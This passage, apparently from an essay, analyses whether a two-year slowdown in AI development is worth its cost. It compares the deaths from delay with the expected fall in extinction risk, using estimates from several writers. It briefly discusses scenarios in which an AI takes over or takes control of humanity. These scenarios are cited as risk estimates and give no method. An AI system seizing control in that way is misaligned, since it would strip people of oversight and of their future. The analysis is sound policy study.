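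In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. His break-even rate could therefore be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 points a year. The 0.54 points a year in the first row of the table is within that range, so the calculation is consistent with both of his answers. He opposes delay mainly because he thinks the risk is already very low and waiting would barely reduce it.

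Two amateur calculations also imply rates. The first, *Guys I might be an e/acc*, assumes that AGI is 40 years away and that a ten-year pause would halve the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. At 60 million deaths a year, the pause adds 600 million deaths and prevents an expected 400 million, a net increase of 200 million. The pause would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points to break even.

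Readers found two problems with this method. It counts deaths instead of years of life, so postponing an extinction that is certain by ten years adds 600 million deaths to the count, even though billions of people would live longer. It also assumes that nobody dies after a successful launch. If we count years, using the same risks and today's death rate, the pause still reduces expected years of life if people live 1,400 years after a successful launch, but increases them if people gain only 20.

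The other calculation, by a supporter of a pause, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well in 2034 and a 70% chance in 2100. It assumes the 66-year delay loses only 1% of the value of a good future, so a rise from 50% to 50.5% would have been enough to justify waiting.

| Who gave the rate | Stated or implied rate | Equivalent for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Forum commenter, deaths only | 0.002 points a year | 0.004 points |
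| Supporter of a pause until 2100 | 0.5 points for 66 years | 0.015 points |
| Forum commenter, everything considered | 0.1 points a year | 0.2 points |
| *Guys I might be an e/acc* | 7.5 points for 10 years | 1.5 points |
| Barnett | Between 0.1 and 10 points a year | Between 0.2 and 20 points |

The estimates differ mostly because each person counts different lives. The first amateur calculation's estimate of 1.5 points is close to the 1.1 points for people alive today, because its author cares very little about whether humanity continues. The commenter's estimate of 0.2 points is close to the figure for the total view with background risk.

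### How much risk two years would remove

Researchers would have to remove just under 3% of the remaining risk each year to lower a 20% risk of extinction by 1.1 percentage points in two years. There is no direct evidence about whether they could, because nobody has measured the risk before and after a period of safety research, and the AI industry has never slowed down for two years. Amodei says the reduction could be large but gives no number.

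Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives judgement-based estimates of the chance of an AI takeover: 7% if strong international cooperation gives safety researchers about ten years, and 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. Dividing the difference by ten gives a reduction of almost seven percentage points a year, far more than is needed to justify the delay. But governments and companies also try harder in the first scenario, so the extra time can't explain the whole difference. Some takeovers might also leave people alive.

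The commenter who gave the 0.1-point rate guessed that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. If halving it took five years at a steady rate, a 20% risk would fall to about 15% after two years. Barnett expects almost no improvement, because he thinks people make technology safer mainly by using it. If he is right, and success would bring 1,400 years of life, the average person would lose about 15 years from the slowdown.

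Amodei believes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's highest standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

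Even if Lifland is right, a two-year slowdown could be worthwhile. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18.9% is far easier than making superintelligence safe. If researchers removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the risk would fall to about 16% after two years. In the 1,400-year case, the delay would add about 37 years to the average person's expected life, and by the same calculation, waiting longer would be worthwhile.

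A fall of 1.1 points seems achievable if companies spend the two years on safety. Amodei wants them to use the time to improve their day-to-day operations, train models to act on human values, study what happens inside the models and test them more thoroughly. Today's models are useful for all of this. But if companies kept most of their staff on making AI more capable, the extra two years might achieve very little.

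### How a slowdown could backfire

A slowdown could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". For example, during the slowdown someone might use systems slightly short of AGI to build vast swarms of autonomous drones, or those systems might destabilise politics by making it harder to know what is true. Amodei's answer would be to slow down before models reach that level, which would postpone these dangers too.

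An early slowdown would also come before AGI exists, when Bostrom expects safety to improve more slowly. At the 5% yearly improvement in his scenarios, a 20% risk would still fall by about two percentage points in two years. That is enough in every row of the table except the one where life is twice as good.

Progress might also jump when the slowdown ends. If companies stopped training larger models but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could make up much of the lost time in a few months. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new model before the next one arrived. Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining would gain only two or three days, which suggests that a narrow restriction may achieve little. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, because that would also slow how quickly they improve their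 methods.

The most serious danger is that careful developers slow down and less careful ones don't. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to protect American models from theft, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. Lifland thinks a slowdown needs to last many years, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. But early reactions from Trump and the Global Times suggest that neither government would easily agree to a joint slowdown.

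Suppose there is a 30% chance that the slowdown fails, meaning that the launch comes two years later but is no safer. In the 1,400-year case, the risk then has to fall by about 1.6 points when the slowdown works (1.1 ÷ 0.7). If a failure also raises the risk by five points, because a careless developer catches up, the risk has to fall by 3.7 points when the slowdown works. That is just below the 3.8 points researchers would achieve by removing 10% of the risk a year.

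On the total view, the same 30% chance of failure raises the required risk reduction from 0.16 percentage points to 0.23 if failure only wastes time, and to 2.4 if it also adds five points of risk. Supporters of a slowdown who care mainly about future generations can therefore almost ignore the lost time, but they have to take the risk that it backfires as seriously as anyone else does.

### Errors to look for

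Calculations like this one often use the wrong death rate. With Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high for such a short delay, the required fall in the first row would be 4.0 points instead of 1.1, and many worthwhile slowdowns would look harmful.

Discounting can cause an error in the opposite direction. The calculation already includes the chance of dying, so someone who discounts by 2.5% a year only to allow for that chance counts it twice. This shrinks 1,400 years of life to about 39 and lowers the required fall from 1.1 points to less than 0.1.

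Different arrival dates are also easy to mix up. In Lifland's model, a 60–90-day waiting period delays a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, but it delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. About 10 million people die worldwide in two months, and 18 to 26 million die in three and a half to five. Neither milestone is the date on which patients receive new treatments. Anyone who counts deaths until one event and the fall in risk until another is comparing two different slowdowns.

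Finally, people could survive the launch but lose control to an AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction and another 20% chance that an AI takes control but leaves people to live out their ordinary 40 years. The expected total for a launch today is then 848 years (0.6 × 1,400 + 0.2 × 40), not the 1,120 in the table. Counting all survival as success also leaves out one way a slowdown could help, which is by making such a takeover less likely. Each percentage point moved from takeover to a good outcome adds 13.6 years to the average life, almost as much as a one-point fall in extinction risk.
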